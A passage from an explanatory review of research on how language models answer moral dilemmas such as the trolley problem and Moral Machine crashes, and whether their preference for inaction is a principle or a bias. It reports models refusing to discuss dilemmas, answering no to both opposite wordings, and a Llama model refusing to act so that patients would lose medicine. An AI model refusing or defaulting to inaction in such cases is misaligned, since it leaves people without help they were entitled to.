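| Yes | 41.5% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 40.1% |
| No | 30.7% | 0.0% | 89.0% | 19.4% |
| No clear answer | 26.1% | 0.7% | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| Refusal to discuss it | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 33.1% |

GPT-4o never recommended pushing the man off the footbridge, but o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, recommended it twice as often as it advised against it. Both models treated the two cases differently even though the number of lives is the same in each, so a single weight on action versus inaction can't describe either model.

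These famous cases may also be poor guides to how models answer other dilemmas. Philosophers have written about the trolley problem for decades, and a model may have learned the usual verdict along with the story. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which compares models with and without extended reasoning, warns against treating later models' answers to its own published scenarios as a fresh test. Models seem more cautious in less familiar dilemmas. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that most models lean towards keeping a moral rule, usually giving the rule-breaking option a probability below 25%. Newer and larger models such as GPT-5.1 were more decisive than older ones, firmly favouring one side in each scenario. But a decisive model can still be inconsistent, because it can be equally sure when it answers no to two opposite wordings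 of a question.

Developers can also change these preferences with training data that never mentions crashes. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on a small set of invented answers to economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. One version learned to pursue its own interest, and the other to weigh that interest against how it would want everyone to act. Both then endorsed driverless cars that save the most people. The self-interested version was less willing to buy such a car when family members would be riding in it, much like the people in the surveys by Bonnefon and his colleagues. The other version's willingness to buy didn't depend on who was on board.

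### Age and the distance from human answers

Age is one of the nine factors in tests based on the Moral Machine. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* ran these tests on 52 models and found that most shared the human preference for saving more lives and for saving people over animals. Proprietary models and open models with over 10 billion parameters came fairly close to human answers, but updating a model didn't reliably bring it closer.

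Closeness to human judgments is a poor measure of how a model treats age, because it merges all nine factors into one number. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* scores each model on 10,000 generated crashes by the straight-line distance between its nine effects and the human ones. The human effect of age was 0.49, so a model that ignored age but matched people on everything else would be 0.49 away from them. The human effect of number is about as large, so a model that gave almost no weight to the number of deaths but matched people on everything else, including age, would get about the same score. The scores would be similar even though the first model ignores age, as German law requires of a car, and the second would alarm almost everyone.

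These effects may be unreliable. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the way earlier studies presented the options had confounded their results. Relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' answers. They concluded that the earlier claims about models' moral judgements "cannot be upheld". To measure how much weight a model gives to age, a developer would therefore have to vary the order and labels of the options as well as the number of older people at risk.

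### Telling a principle from a bias

Lee and colleagues are careful not to claim that acting is better than doing nothing. In their surgical example, a model might advise a patient to let an operation go ahead if it is already scheduled, but not to arrange one if it isn't. They treat this as a sign of bias because the medical facts are the same. In ordinary life the facts would seldom be the same, because a doctor has probably recommended any operation that is already scheduled, which is a good reason to let it go ahead. Similarly, the friend who is about to kill the deer has presumably looked at it and judged this kindest. Someone who answers no to both versions of a question may be deferring to whoever set events in motion.

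A researcher could check this by making the default arbitrary, so that it carries no information. For example, a clerk's error could have put the operation on the schedule, or the driver and the friend could have tossed a coin to decide what would happen unless somebody objected. A model that was deferring to other people's judgement should then give consistent answers, while a model that simply prefers inaction should keep answering no.

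Other changes would test whether a model believes in the act-omission distinction. In some cases inaction itself does harm, as when Foot's driver fails to steer or Woollard's hospital car drives on. A model that believes in the distinction should intervene in these cases, while one that merely favours inaction should not. The distinction also allows the number of lives at stake to matter, so a model that believes in it should intervene when doing so would save enough lives, unless it also accepts something like the German ban on offsetting.

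It would also help to show a model its two answers side by side. A preference that disappears on inspection, as the Moral Machine users' preference for high status did, is hard to call a principle. But models readily produce reasons for whatever they have just answered, as the failure of the second-thoughts instructions suggests, so a stated principle is informative only if it predicts the model's answers to new cases.

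The evidence so far suggests bias in many cases but not all. Step-by-step thinking removed about half of the double noes by making the answers consistent, which should not have happened if they expressed a considered view. A third survived, and some of those could be principled. The Llama comparison suggests that chatbot training introduced the preference unintentionally, though it could still be a good one. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that choosing which biases a model should keep is itself an ethical decision, and considers judging each bias by its real-world results. That is difficult here because people who disagree about the act-omission distinction will also disagree about which results are good.

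A developer could settle the matter for its own models by writing the preference down. It would then have to choose between limiting what the model does and listing harms the model must prevent. A limit might forbid the model to help anyone kill. A model can obey all its limits at once by declining to act, but duties to prevent harm can conflict, as happens under Asimov's clause on inaction when people will be hurt whatever the machine does. Limits are also easier to enforce, because a reviewer can see what a model did but has to guess at what it might have prevented. However, a model with only limits may let something terrible happen that it could have stopped.

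Even strict limits on what a model may do would justify few of the cases where it answered no twice, because such limits rule out particular acts and leave the model free to intervene in other ways. For example, no rule against doing harm required Llama to refuse to withdraw the report on the doctor's colleague, and its refusal would have left poor patients without their medicine.
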